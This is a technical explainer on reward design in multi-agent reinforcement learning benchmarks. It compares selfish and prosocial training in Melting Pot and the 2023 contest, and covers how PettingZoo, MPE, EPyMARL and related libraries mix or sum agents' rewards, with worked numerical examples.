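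The Melting Pot researchers trained each algorithm once on each substrate, with one agent per player and a billion training steps per agent. At test time they drew focal agents at random from the group. For reference, they also tested an agent that acts at random and "exploiters", selfish A3C agents trained for up to a billion steps on the test scenario itself.

The prosocial agents generally did worse. The published returns cover 55 scenarios in which focal agents meet bots, excluding Clean Up and the zero-sum games. The selfish version scored higher in 50 of them for A3C and in 43 for each of the other two algorithms. Each number comes from one training run, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but the overall direction is clear.

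Clean Up went the other way. The table gives the focal per-capita return in five situations.

| Who plays Clean Up | A3C selfish | A3C prosocial | OPRE selfish | OPRE prosocial | V-MPO selfish | V-MPO prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven agents that trained together | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Seven copies of one agent | 0.0 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Four agents, three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 28.4 |
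| Six agents, one bot that cleans if another player does | 35.7 | 144.9 | 76.8 | 124.9 | 65.8 | 250.5 |
| Three agents, four bots that clean | 91.5 | 380.3 | 330.6 | 290.7 | 280.5 | 354.5 |

According to Leibo and colleagues, only the prosocial versions learned policies significantly better than random play in this game. The selfish agents did learn to pick apples, though. Selfish OPRE agents earned more than prosocial ones when four bots did the cleaning, but they earned nothing when the cleaning was left to them.

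The exploiters help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of playing with unfamiliar players. In the scenario with three bots that never clean, the selfish exploiter also scored 0.0, although it had trained on that scenario. Prosocial V-MPO agents, which had never encountered those bots, scored 28.4. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters with rewards shared inside the focal group might give a better upper bound in games like this.

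### Separate networks and copies of one network

This experiment is the best-known comparison of selfish and prosocial training on Melting Pot, but its agents did not share weights. Leibo and colleagues describe training $N$ agents, one for each player, and the scores they report confirm that the agents used different networks.

The evidence comes from universalisation mode, a test without bots (second row of the table above). The evaluators pick one agent from the trained group and put a copy of it in every seat, to see what happens when everyone behaves like it. In Metabolic Cycles, where players carry molecules around to keep two chemical reactions going, the selfish OPRE group scored 237.9 when its members played together, but copies of a single member scored 1.5. Each agent had learned one part of the job and relied on the others for the rest. If the whole group had shared one network,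 the training games would already have consisted of copies, and the two scores would differ only by sampling noise.

The results therefore show what happens when separate learners train on their own or on shared rewards. Some of this should carry over to a shared policy. If the players' roles are interchangeable, and all the agents start with the same weights and follow their exact expected gradients, they make the same change at every step. They then stay identical and follow the same path as a shared policy. Real agents start with different random weights and see different episodes, so their policies diverge and they can learn different jobs. A shared policy can divide up the work only if its copies choose different jobs based on what each observes.

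In Clean Up, this difference matters for the prosocial agents too. The V-MPO group scored 188.6 together, but copies of one member averaged 13.5, presumably because some members mostly cleaned and others mostly harvested. Seven copies of a cleaner would leave the apples unpicked, while seven copies of a harvester would have none to pick. We therefore can't use 188.6 to estimate what one shared prosocial policy would earn. Such a policy would train with copies of itself from the start and might learn to switch between the two jobs, but the experiment didn't test this.

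For a shared policy, the universalisation score is the prosocial objective from the first section divided by the number of players. Prosocial training therefore raises it directly, while selfish training can lower it, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues point out that anyone could build universalisation into training, and that it would then no longer test generalisation. Agents that share weights are already trained this way, so their universalisation score adds no information to their ordinary training score.

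A low universalisation score is not a measure of selfishness, as two versions of an apple-harvesting game show. In both, apples grow back more slowly when few other apples are nearby, and a patch that loses all its apples never recovers. In the open version, anyone can reach any patch. Copies of selfish agents scored about 16 with all three algorithms, roughly half the 30.3 that random agents earned, because random agents leave more apples to regrow. Copies of prosocial agents scored between 43.7 and 65.9.

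In the closed version, the apples grow in rooms that one player can defend. A player that strips the trees in its own room loses its own future reward, so even a selfish player has reason to hold back. Copies of selfish agents scored 29.0, 30.0 and 78.5 with A3C, OPRE and V-MPO, while copies of prosocial agents scored 5.8, 17.3 and 8.9. Selfishly trained copies do badly when each can gain at the others' expense, and the layout of the map can be enough to prevent that.

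### Why the prosocial agents did worse

Leibo and colleagues offer two explanations. Sharing rewards complicates credit assignment and can produce lazy agents, as on SMAC. Prosocial agents also practise only with other cooperators, so defectors can exploit them at test time.

If the problem is credit assignment, prosocial agents should score poorly even with their own training group, whereas if it is exploitation, they should score well with that group and lower mainly when they meet defectors. The returns for OPRE allow a rough check of the two explanations.

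| Game and situation | Selfish OPRE | Prosocial OPRE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolic Cycles, training group | 237.9 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Stag Hunt, training group | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt, one agent among seven hare players | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Stag Hunt, one agent among seven stag players | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, training group | 7.1 | 22.8 | 0.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, six agents and two defectors | 7.3 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
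| Prisoner's Dilemma, one agent among seven cooperators | 28.2 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

Metabolic Cycles fits the first explanation. The prosocial agents learned almost nothing there even among themselves, with no unfamiliar player to blame.

Stag Hunt partly fits the second. Two players who both choose "stag" earn 4 each, a player who chooses "hare" earns 2 whatever the other player does, and a player who chooses stag against hare earns nothing. Prosocial OPRE agents did better than selfish ones in training, then did little better than random play among hare players. But they also earned less than half as much as selfish agents among stag players, who were cooperating and had no way to exploit them.

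Exploitation explains the Prisoner's Dilemma results even less well. Two defectors cut the prosocial agents' return from 22.8 to 6.6, as the explanation predicts, but this left them only slightly behind the selfish agents. The large gap appeared among cooperators. Part of it comes from the payoffs, since defecting against a cooperator earns a reward of 4 and cooperating earns 3, but that can't account for a fivefold difference. The rule for who stays in the game probably matters more. After each encounter, the player with the lower reward drops out for 200 steps. If the rewards are equal, the player who started the encounter stays and the other drops out. Which of two cooperators stays makes a large difference to an agent scored alone, but little to one trained on the group's average.

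This points to the scoring as a third cause. The prosocial agents learned to raise everybody's return, but the score counted only the focal agents' returns. Leibo and colleagues also measured the bots' returns, leaving out zero-sum games and scenarios with more focal agents than bots. On average, the bots earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had trained poorly. So in many games the prosocial agents helped players whose returns the score leaves out. It is unclear how much of the overall deficit this explains, because the published comparison doesn't separate it from the other two causes.

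Agapiou and colleagues repeated the experiment on a suite with more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, this time with three training runs per substrate. They again trained individual agents, usually one per player, and prosocial training again did worse overall. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents clearly beat random play, as before. They also did best in Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, open apple harvesting and a harvesting game in which two players must defend a room together. The successor to A3C moved from last to first among the algorithms, which Agapiou and colleagues attribute mostly to a component that rescales rewards. Such a change can evidently affect results as much as the choice of algorithm, which is a reason not to treat the 2021 gaps as fixed properties of selfish or prosocial rewards.

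### Winning the contest without helping the strangers

A public contest used the benchmark in 2023. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios they had not seen. The scenarios came from four games: Clean Up; Prisoner's Dilemma; Allelopathic Harvest, in which players plant berries; and Territory: Rooms, in which players claim walls and can destroy them. Eight teams beat the organisers' best baseline.

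The organisers wanted to reward cooperative intelligence, which they defined informally as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. They defined social welfare as the sum of all players' returns, bots included, but ranked the teams by focal per-capita return. A team can therefore raise its score while lowering social welfare. If four focal agents and three bots each earn 100, the score is 100 and the welfare is 700. If the focal agents instead earn 110 each while leaving the bots with nothing, the score rises to 110 and the welfare falls to 440.

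Something close to this happened. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low ones. In one recording from Territory: Rooms, two focal agents kill the only bot nearby and then divide the territory peacefully between themselves. Trivedi and colleagues found that the problem was worst among hand-written policies, including the winning entry. They had chosen the score assuming that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not allowed for entrants programming agents to do so.

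The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how the winner's agents recognised one another and played three of the games. In Territory: Rooms, they opened with a fixed routine of turning and firing, and assumed that any neighbour that didn't do the same was a bot. In Clean Up, they lined up against the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest became harvesters. The cleaners left to pick apples whenever they saw enough other players in the river. In Prisoner's Dilemma, they preferred to collect the resource that stands for defection.

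None of this breaks the contest's rules, and it is quite effective cooperation within the focal group. But it means a good score is weak evidence that a team's agents cooperate with outsiders. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that using several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial strategies better than using one, and that ranking teams within each game would have stopped teams from winning by doing well in only a few games.

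Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, went back to the contest data to ask which abilities the entries had. The organisers had tagged each scenario with the social demands it makes, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven tags that went with lower scores and fitted a statistical model to each entry. For scenario $i$, the model predicts a score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of

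$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \big[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\big].$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if scenario $i$ includes demand $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet that demand, and $\rho$ is a base rate used for each absent demand. An entry with $\rho = 0.95$ would have a predicted score of about 0.70 in a scenario with no demands. If reciprocity were the only demand and the entry's ability to meet it were 0.6, the prediction would drop to about 0.44.

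Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base rates, meaning they did well where the scenario made none of these demands, but they were not consistently better at meeting the demands. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities to reciprocate and follow conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading entries, including some that used learning, may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no extra benefit.

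That reading is plausible and agrees with the poor returns of the bots, but the estimates are rough. Some demands appear in only a handful of scenarios, and several tags coincided exactly, which makes those abilities impossible to distinguish from the data. The model predicted scores badly for several entries, which Tešić and colleagues left out of the comparison of abilities. The model also doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to. An entry that was just very good at Territory: Rooms could therefore appear to be good at scenarios without social demands, if those scenarios overlap with that game's.

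### What the entrants trained on

The contest also shows that people assign rewards in different ways when the environment leaves the choice to them. The organisers supplied starter code for RLlib with a baseline of independently learning agents, and most entries built on this code. Its wrapper connects a Melting Pot game to RLlib's multi-agent interface and shrinks the images that agents see from 88 to 11 pixels on each side. Neither operation combines the players' rewards. A separate setting, the policy mapping, determines whether the agents share weights.

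The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes several approaches by entrants who used learning. One team added the individual rewards into a single total and trained with VDN, one of the methods tested on SMAC. In Clean Up, another team tracked which players had cleaned the river in the last ten steps and rewarded them whenever anyone ate an apple. This rule is narrower than sharing all rewards, because it rewards cleaners for the apples they helped to grow and gives nothing to players who stand by. The team reasoned that rewarding every use of the cleaning action would encourage agents to repeat it without learning where to clean.

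In Clean Up, a third group, MeltingTeam, trained one policy shared by all its agents and gave each agent a prosocial reward, the average reward of the whole group. The team reports that sharing the policy made learning more sample-efficient. In other experiments, each agent picked a "persona" at random at the start of each episode. The reward for some personas rose with the population's average reward, and for others it fell as the average rose, so a single game could contain agents training to help the group and agents training to harm it.

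MeltingTeam's Clean Up entry came closest in the contest to testing prosocial training on shared weights, but it can't isolate the effect of that training. The team also rewarded agents for each patch of pollution they removed, because apples alone gave them too little reward to learn from. An agent could therefore have learned to clean for that added reward, even without a share of other agents' apples.

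## PettingZoo: separate rewards, with the mixture set inside each environment

Melting Pot applies one scoring rule to all its games, but in PettingZoo the rule varies by environment. PettingZoo is a library of otherwise unrelated games, from chess to physics puzzles, that share a programming interface, so researchers can reuse training code across them. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2021) presented the library with 63 environments as a multi-agent counterpart to Gym, the standard interface for single-agent learning. The library always returns a separate reward for each agent, but those rewards can be equal. Each environment's author decides whether they differ, and sometimes includes a setting that lets the user change this.

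### Rewards all at once, or turn by turn

PettingZoo has two interfaces. In the parallel one, as the Farama Foundation's *Parallel API* shows, the training code passes every agent's action to a single `step` call and gets back several dictionaries, including one that lists each agent's reward. In a game with three agents, PettingZoo allows equal rewards, such as 2, 2 and 2, or different ones, such as 3, 0 and −1. The Farama Foundation's base code has no standard field for declaring that agents share a reward, so a user has to read the environment's documentation or source to find out whether they do.

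In the other interface, the default Agent Environment Cycle (AEC), agents act one at a time. Before an agent acts, the training code calls `last()`, which returns that agent's observation and reward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage*, this reward is the total the agent has received since it last acted. Terry and colleagues explain that the reward comes this late because the other agents' moves can still affect it, so it isn't final until they have all acted.

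`last()` relies on two dictionaries. The `rewards` dictionary holds what each agent earned from the most recent move, whichever agent made it. The other holds a running total of each agent's rewards. When an agent moves, the environment resets that agent's total to zero, then adds the new rewards to every agent's total.

Suppose player A makes a move that earns A 1 point, and player B's reply lowers A's score by 3. On A's next turn, `last()` returns −2, while the `rewards` dictionary has −3 for A. Training code that read the dictionary only on A's turns would miss the point A earned by its own move. The −2 arrives with the observation for A's next action, so the training code has to credit it to A's previous action.

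To turn separate rewards into a team reward in the parallel interface, a wrapper only has to add up the rewards in the dictionary and give every agent the total. In the turn-based interface, it has to do this after every move. If it waited until agent A's turn to add up the running totals, it would miss whatever agent B had earned before B's latest move, because that move reset B's total.

Terry and colleagues argue that rewarding agents move by move makes it easier to see where a reward came from. Their example is Pursuit, a game in which eight pursuers try to surround 30 evaders, and each pursuer that contributes to a capture earns 5. The original code moved the pursuers, moved the evaders at random, and then checked for captures. A pursuer could therefore make the right move and earn nothing because an evader randomly moved away. Swapping two lines of code removed this randomness and raised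 the expected reward of the learned policy by up to 22%. The example shows that reward timing affects learning, but it doesn't show whether one pursuer should also learn from another's captures.

### One step of simple_spread

The best-known PettingZoo task with a mixed reward is `simple_spread`, in which three agents have to cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. The Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* source code computes two quantities. The first is a group term $G$, which is the same for everyone. For each landmark, the code finds the distance to the closest agent, and $G$ is minus the sum of these distances. The second is $C_i$, the number of other agents that agent $i$ is touching. A setting called `local_ratio`, written $\lambda$ here, mixes the two:

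$$r_i = (1-\lambda)\,G - \lambda\,C_i.$$

The default is $\lambda = 0.5$.

In a step where the closest agents are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 away from the three landmarks, $G = -2$. If agents A and B are touching in that step and C is on its own, A and B each get a penalty of 1, regardless of who ran into whom.

| `local_ratio` | Agent A (colliding) | Agent B (colliding) | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
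| 0.5 (default) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

So the agents have individual rewards by default. A user who prints the rewards for a few steps could easily think the agents share one reward, because the three values are identical on every step without a collision.

Changing `local_ratio` also changes what the agents are rewarded for, so it doesn't simply move them from prosocial training at 0 to selfish training at 1. At 0, they all receive the same reward, but collisions are no longer penalized. At 1, the landmarks no longer count, and the agents can only learn to keep apart. To compare selfish with prosocial training on the same task, a user has to keep `local_ratio` fixed and add up the agents' rewards afterwards.

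Adding up the agents' rewards can change which behavior training encourages. Suppose agent A can take a shortcut that improves the group term by $g$ over the episode but makes it collide with one other agent for one step. Ignoring discounting, A's own return changes by $(1-\lambda)g - \lambda$. The total for $N$ agents changes by $N(1-\lambda)g - 2\lambda$, because all of them gain from the better coverage and only two receive the collision penalty. With three agents, the default ratio and $g = 0.8$, A loses 0.1 and the group gains 0.2. Prosocial training therefore encourages the shortcut, which selfish training discourages, so the prosocial agents collide more.

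The difference grows with team size. At the default ratio, a selfish agent should accept the collision only if $g$ is greater than 1. The threshold for prosocial agents is $2/N$, which is 0.67 for three agents and 0.2 for ten.

### The same task in OpenAI's code

PettingZoo's `simple_spread` comes from OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*, a set of small two-dimensional games released with a 2017 paper on multi-agent learning. OpenAI's written description of the task resembles PettingZoo's: agents get more reward when they are close to the landmarks and are penalized for collisions. It doesn't mention that the agents share their rewards.

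The sharing happens in two other places. The file for `simple_spread` sets `world.collaborative = True`, and the general environment code, which runs all the games, copies this value into a variable called `shared_reward`. After every step, the environment code computes each agent's reward and the sum of all the rewards. If `shared_reward` is on, every agent receives the sum instead of its own reward.

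For the step in the table, the individual rewards before this replacement should be −3, −3 and −2, which add up to −8. The code instead gives every agent −11, because it checks each agent for collisions with all agents, including itself, and an agent is always at distance zero from itself. This subtracts an extra 1 from each of the three individual rewards on every step. PettingZoo's version doesn't count an agent as colliding with itself.

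The extra penalty doesn't change which behaviour is best, because it is the same whatever the agents do and nothing in the original game ends an episode early. But it does change the scores, so returns from the two versions can't be compared directly. If the step in the table were repeated 25 times, PettingZoo's default episode length, each agent would have an undiscounted return of −275 in OpenAI's version. In PettingZoo's version, A and B would have −37.5 and C would have −25.

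No value of `local_ratio` reproduces OpenAI's objective. At 0 the agents share a reward that leaves out collisions, and at any higher value they no longer share a reward. But adding up PettingZoo's default rewards does reproduce it. In the example, −1.5, −1.5 and −1.0 add up to −4, half of −8, and the same ratio holds at every step. Training code therefore restores the original objective, apart from the scale and the constant penalty, if it sums the rewards, as the EPyMARL library does, but not if it passes them through unchanged.

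In an early version of *PettingZoo*, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) write that they added parameters for local rewards to the particle environments, with defaults matching the 2017 paper. In `simple_spread`, the mixture does match, since both versions give the landmark term and the agent's own collisions equal weight. But the rewards that reach the learner differ, at least judging by the released code, because OpenAI's version then adds the agents' rewards together. PettingZoo's file still contains the line `world.collaborative = True`, so someone searching the code for that flag could wrongly conclude that PettingZoo adds them together too.

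The same setting works differently in a second task, `simple_reference`, where two agents each have a target landmark that only the other agent knows, so they have to communicate. According to the Farama Foundation's *Simple Reference*, the local reward depends on an agent's own distance from its target and the group reward on the average distance, again with `local_ratio` at 0.5. If the penalties for the two distances are 1 and 3, the average is 2, and the agents receive −1.5 and −2.5. OpenAI's version, which also sets `collaborative` for this task, would give both agents −4. A `local_ratio` of 0 would give both agents −2, half of OpenAI's value, if both versions measure distance the same way. This works because the group term is the average of the individual terms, unlike in `simple_spread`, where collisions appear only in the individual term.

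### Which simple_spread a paper used

According to the Farama Foundation's *MPE (moved to MPE2)*, the particle environments have since moved again, to their own package, MPE2, and importing them from PettingZoo now produces an error with directions to the new package. The environments kept their names and version numbers, so `simple_spread_v3` can refer to code in either package, though the default `local_ratio` is 0.5 in both. The Farama Foundation's *MPE* page describes the environments as OpenAI's with several minor fixes, including "making the rewards consistent", a phrase that doesn't make clear that a team reward has become three individual ones.

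MPE2 also has options that PettingZoo's version lacked, including a curriculum, off by default, that makes training harder in stages. According to the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* page for MPE2, agents receive no collision penalty in the first stage, and the second stage restores it. Since only collisions make one agent's reward differ from another's, agents trained with this option start with a team reward and switch to individual rewards partway through.

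The training library OpenRL still uses OpenAI's rule. In its copy of the particle environments, *multiagent env* sets `shared_reward` from the `collaborative` flag, and *simple spread* sets that flag to true. XuanCe's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* page instead lists tasks under PettingZoo's version names and refers readers to PettingZoo for details. Two papers can therefore report results on `simple_spread` with the same number of agents and the same learning algorithm, but for agents trained on different objectives, only one set of which would take the shortcut in the earlier example.

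OpenAI has archived its own repository. The code now displays a warning that encourages researchers to switch to the maintained version except when comparing against results from the old one. This is sensible, but it only helps if the older paper states which version it used. A reader needs to know the package, the value of `local_ratio` and whether anything summed the rewards before training, none of which can be determined from the task's name.

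### Predators that share, soldiers that don't

An environment can also give agents a team reward without the `collaborative` flag. In OpenAI's `simple_tag`, three slow predators chase one faster prey. The file doesn't set the flag, and the code calls a separate reward function for each agent, which suggests individual rewards. But the function for a predator adds 10 for every predator touching the prey, so if one predator catches the prey, all three earn 10 and the prey loses 10.

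This game also shows why summing the whole reward dictionary can be a mistake. The four rewards of 10, 10, 10 and −10 sum to 20, so a wrapper that gave every agent this total would reward the prey for being caught. In games with opposing sides, a user who wants prosocial training has to sum rewards within each team.

Battle, the game mentioned earlier in which 81 agents on each side earn individual rewards, has also moved from PettingZoo to a separate package, MAgent2. The Farama Foundation's *Battle* page lists all the rewards and notes that individual rewards make coordination difficult. An agent loses 0.005 on every step and 0.1 for every attack, but gains 0.2 for attacking an opponent, so a hit earns a net 0.095. It gains 5 for killing an opponent and loses 0.1 for dying.

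Each agent has 10 health points and each attack removes 2, so it takes five hits to kill an unharmed opponent. Agents slowly recover health, so attacking together works better because the hits land quickly. The rewards do little to encourage this. If the bonus for a kill goes to whoever lands the final hit, then four of five cooperating attackers earn 0.095 each and the fifth earns 5.095, so an agent might do better to wait near a fight that others have started.

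An agent trained on its own reward also has no reason to sacrifice itself, as a marine on SMAC might. If it dies luring an opponent towards its teammates, it loses 0.1 and any reward it might have earned later, and it gets nothing when they kill the opponent.

The documentation doesn't cite an experiment for its claim about coordination, and summing each side's rewards might not help, because with 81 agents on a side, credit assignment would be harder than on any of the SMAC maps above. The agents' names begin with `red` or `blue`, so it would be easy to write a wrapper that sums each side's rewards separately to test this.

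### Pistonball's abandoned mixture

In Pistonball, 20 pistons in a row move up and down to roll a ball to the left wall. Each piston sees only its immediate surroundings. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pistonball* page, every piston receives the same reward at each step. That reward is the distance the ball just moved left, as a percentage of its starting distance from the wall, minus a time penalty of 0.1. In the page's example, the ball starts the game 300 pixels from the wall and later moves from 180 pixels away to 175, which gives a distance reward of about 1.67. After the time penalty, all 20 pistons receive about 1.57, including those far from the ball.

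According to an earlier Farama Foundation documentation page, each piston instead receives a mixture of this team reward and a local reward for pistons close to the ball, weighted by `local_ratio`. The page says the balance between the two is a parameter because it appears to be "critical to learning this environment".

In the Farama Foundation's source code for version 6 of the game, that same description appears at the top of the file but doesn't match the code. `local_ratio` is missing from the list of arguments, and the code fixes it at 0, with a programmer's comment that it "was a bad idea" and that someone should remove the logic. A researcher who relied on the description would have reported a partly individual reward while training on a team reward.

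For the ball's move in the example, the closest piston and the one on either side of it each get a local reward of 2.5 (half of 5 pixels). With a ratio of 0.5, those three pistons would each receive about 2.03 and the other 17 about 0.78, instead of all 20 receiving 1.57.

Pistonball's version history lists changes to the physics, the episode length and the number of pistons, but never mentions `local_ratio`. The parameter seems to have been a real option once, but the version number alone doesn't show whether an older result used it. Users who want to mix the rewards themselves can use MOMAland, a collection of environments with several objectives. Its Farama Foundation documentation describes a version of Pistonball that returns three separate components for each piston, including the team reward and the local reward. The user then has to set the weights in their own code.

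## Training code that merges rewards before learning

Even when an environment gives each agent a separate reward, the training code may add the rewards together before any agent learns from them. EPyMARL, a library for cooperative multi-agent learning, does this by default. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, keeps them separate. The same algorithm in the same environment can therefore train each agent to maximize the group's total reward in EPyMARL but only its own reward in TorchRL.

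### How EPyMARL came to add up rewards

EPyMARL extends PyMARL, an earlier library that worked only with SMAC. SMAC returns one reward for the whole team, so PyMARL's algorithms never had to handle more than one. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) extended the code to compare nine algorithms on 25 tasks, and some of the new environments rewarded each agent separately. According to Agents Lab's *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, such an environment returns a list with one reward per agent, and EPyMARL sums the list. Every agent then trains on the total.

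Papoudakis and colleagues built two of these environments themselves. In Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots earn 1 for each requested shelf they deliver. In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid and pick up food. Each agent and each item of food has a level, and agents can pick up an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. When they pick up an item of level $F$, agent $i$, with level $L_i$, earns

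$$r_i = \frac{F}{\sum_{\text{all items}} F'} \times \frac{L_i}{\sum_{j \text{ loading}} L_j}.$$

The first fraction is the item's share of all the food in the episode, and the second is the agent's share of the combined level of the agents that picked up the item. If the agents collect everything, their returns add up to 1.

If the levels of all the items add up to 10 and agent 1 picks up a level 3 item while agent 2 is somewhere else, agent 1 earns 0.3 and agent 2 earns 0. But the original EPyMARL gave both agents 0.3.

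Summing rewards also removes a conflict of interest. Suppose agent 1 has level 3, so it can lift the item alone for a reward of 0.3, and agent 2 has level 1. If agent 2 joins in, agent 1 gets only 0.225 and agent 2 gets 0.075. When each agent learns from its own reward, agent 2 gains by joining, so agent 1 gains by finishing before agent 2 arrives. When they learn from the sum, which is 0.3 either way, agent 2 should look for other food. Papoudakis and colleagues note that foraging can be partly competitive, but all the tasks in their benchmark gave the agents identical rewards.

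The conflict between individual and team reward disappears in the foraging variant where every agent must help collect every item. Each agent then earns a fixed share of the team's reward throughout an episode, so anything that raises the team's return also raises its own. Two of the benchmark's seven foraging tasks work this way. In the other five, summing the agents' rewards could change which behaviour training encourages.

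### Two settings in version 2

An update to EPyMARL in June 2024 made it possible to train on individual rewards. Agents Lab's *EPyMARL 2.0* describes two new settings. `common_reward`, which is on by default, determines whether all agents receive the same reward. When it is on, `reward_scalarisation` determines whether EPyMARL merges the rewards by `sum`, the default, or `mean`. Agents Lab kept the old behaviour as the default so that new experiments would remain compatible with earlier ones.

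| Settings | Agent 1 trains on | Agent 2 trains on |
|---|---|---|
| `common_reward=True`, `reward_scalarisation="sum"` (default) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| `common_reward=True`, `reward_scalarisation="mean"` | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| `common_reward=False` | 0.3 | 0 |

A user switches to individual rewards by adding `common_reward=False` to the command that starts the run. This setting is separate from the one for weights. If the agents share a policy and `common_reward=False` is set, EPyMARL trains one network using the own-return update from the first section.

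EPyMARL users can easily miss that they can choose between individual rewards and a team reward. *Extended Python MARL framework*, the library's main documentation page, mentions the new setting near the top, but its instructions for adding a custom environment still include the statement "we sum these rewards together". Readers of published results can learn more from the version number than from this page. Agents Lab recommends version 1.0.0 for environments that need the old Gym interface, and that version has no option for individual rewards, so anyone who used it unmodified trained on a team reward.

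The setting also changes what EPyMARL records. With a common reward, `test_return_mean` is the average return from that reward. With individual rewards, EPyMARL logs each agent's return separately, and `test_total_return_mean` is the average of their sum. Comparing a default run with a selfish one therefore means plotting `test_return_mean` for the default run and `test_total_return_mean` for the selfish one. If the default run used `mean` instead of `sum`, the comparison also requires multiplying its returns by the number of agents.

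### Why value decomposition needs one reward

According to EPyMARL's documentation, six of its algorithms can train with `common_reward` set to either `True` or `False`: IQL, IPPO, MAPPO, IA2C, MAA2C and PAC. IA2C and MAA2C are versions of advantage actor-critic, an older policy-gradient method, and PAC stands for Pareto Actor-Critic. Four others, COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, accept only a common reward. MADDPG, which was part of the original benchmark, is on neither list.

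VDN and QMIX, as the section on StarCraft explained, combine the agents' action values into one team value, $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Training moves this value towards a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{o}', \mathbf{a}'),$$

where $\mathbf{o}'$ and $\mathbf{a}'$ are everyone's next observations and actions. There is only one $Q_{\text{tot}}$, so the formula has room for only one reward $r$.

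In the foraging step, $r$ could be 0.3 or 0, depending on whose reward the code used. If a programmer trained $Q_{\text{tot}}$ on both targets and minimised the total squared error, the best fit would be halfway between them. This is the same as using the average reward, 0.15, so neither agent would learn to maximise only its own reward. The programmer could instead train agent 1's own value on the reward of 0.3 and agent 2's on the reward of 0, but the algorithm would then be independent Q-learning rather than VDN.

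An algorithm on the list of six may not suit agents with conflicting interests. PAC, for example, assumes that the other agents will act to reach an outcome where no agent could do better without another doing worse. According to the documentation, this assumption comes from games without conflict. The code will run on individual rewards in the foraging game, but the assumption may be wrong when two agents want the same item.

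### When sum and mean differ

If the number of agents never changes, the sum and mean of their rewards differ only in scale, but the scale can still affect training. Policy-gradient code often adds a small bonus for acting randomly, to keep the agents exploring. With two agents, switching from sum to mean halves the rewards, so the same bonus is twice as large relative to them.

Many configurations remove most of this difference by standardising the rewards, which divides them by their typical spread. Agents Lab's published example configuration for IA2C has this option on, so agents should learn almost identically from the sum and the mean.

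The choice between `sum` and `mean` does change the scores. Four agents that collect all the food have a return of 1 under `sum` and 0.25 under `mean`. Summing can also inflate a reward that the agents already share. In the earlier Pistonball example, each of 20 pistons received 1.57, so the mean would be 1.57 but the sum would be 31.4.

When the number of agents varies, summing their rewards can favour a different policy than averaging them. Suppose a shared policy trains equally often on games with two agents and games with ten, and the agents can't tell which kind they are in. One policy earns each agent 3 in the small games and 1 in the large ones, while another earns each agent 1 in the small games and 2 in the large ones. Averaging favours the first policy, and summing favours the second.

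| Habit | Average of the mean reward | Average of the summed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Better in small games | 2 | 8 |
| Better in large games | 1.5 | 11 |

Training on the mean favours the first habit and training on the sum favours the second, because a large game counts for five times as much in the sum. The mean suits a designer who cares about each game equally, and the sum suits one who cares about each agent equally.

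The mean can cause another problem when agents leave partway through an episode. Suppose three agents earn 3, 3 and 1 per step. If the third leaves, the sum falls from 7 to 6, but the mean of the remaining agents' rewards rises from 2.33 to 3. The first two agents would have a reason to drive the third away. Dividing by the original three agents throughout avoids this, because the result would fall to 2. Every task in EPyMARL's original benchmark has a fixed number of agents, so none of this affects comparisons within a single task.

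### What the 2020 benchmark can show

Papoudakis and colleagues ran all nine algorithms with and without shared weights. Sharing weights raised average returns in every environment except the simple matrix games, though the increases don't look statistically significant. The table gives some of the highest average returns with shared weights, over five training runs.

| Task | IQL | VDN | QMIX | IPPO | MAPPO |
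|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 20.22 | 21.16 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 31.82 | 49.42 |

The policy-gradient methods, IPPO and MAPPO, trained on ten times as much experience because they discard each batch after using it. The other three methods learned almost nothing in the warehouse. Papoudakis and colleagues say VDN and QMIX failed there because rewards are rare, since a robot has to find, carry and deliver the right shelf before any agent receives a reward.

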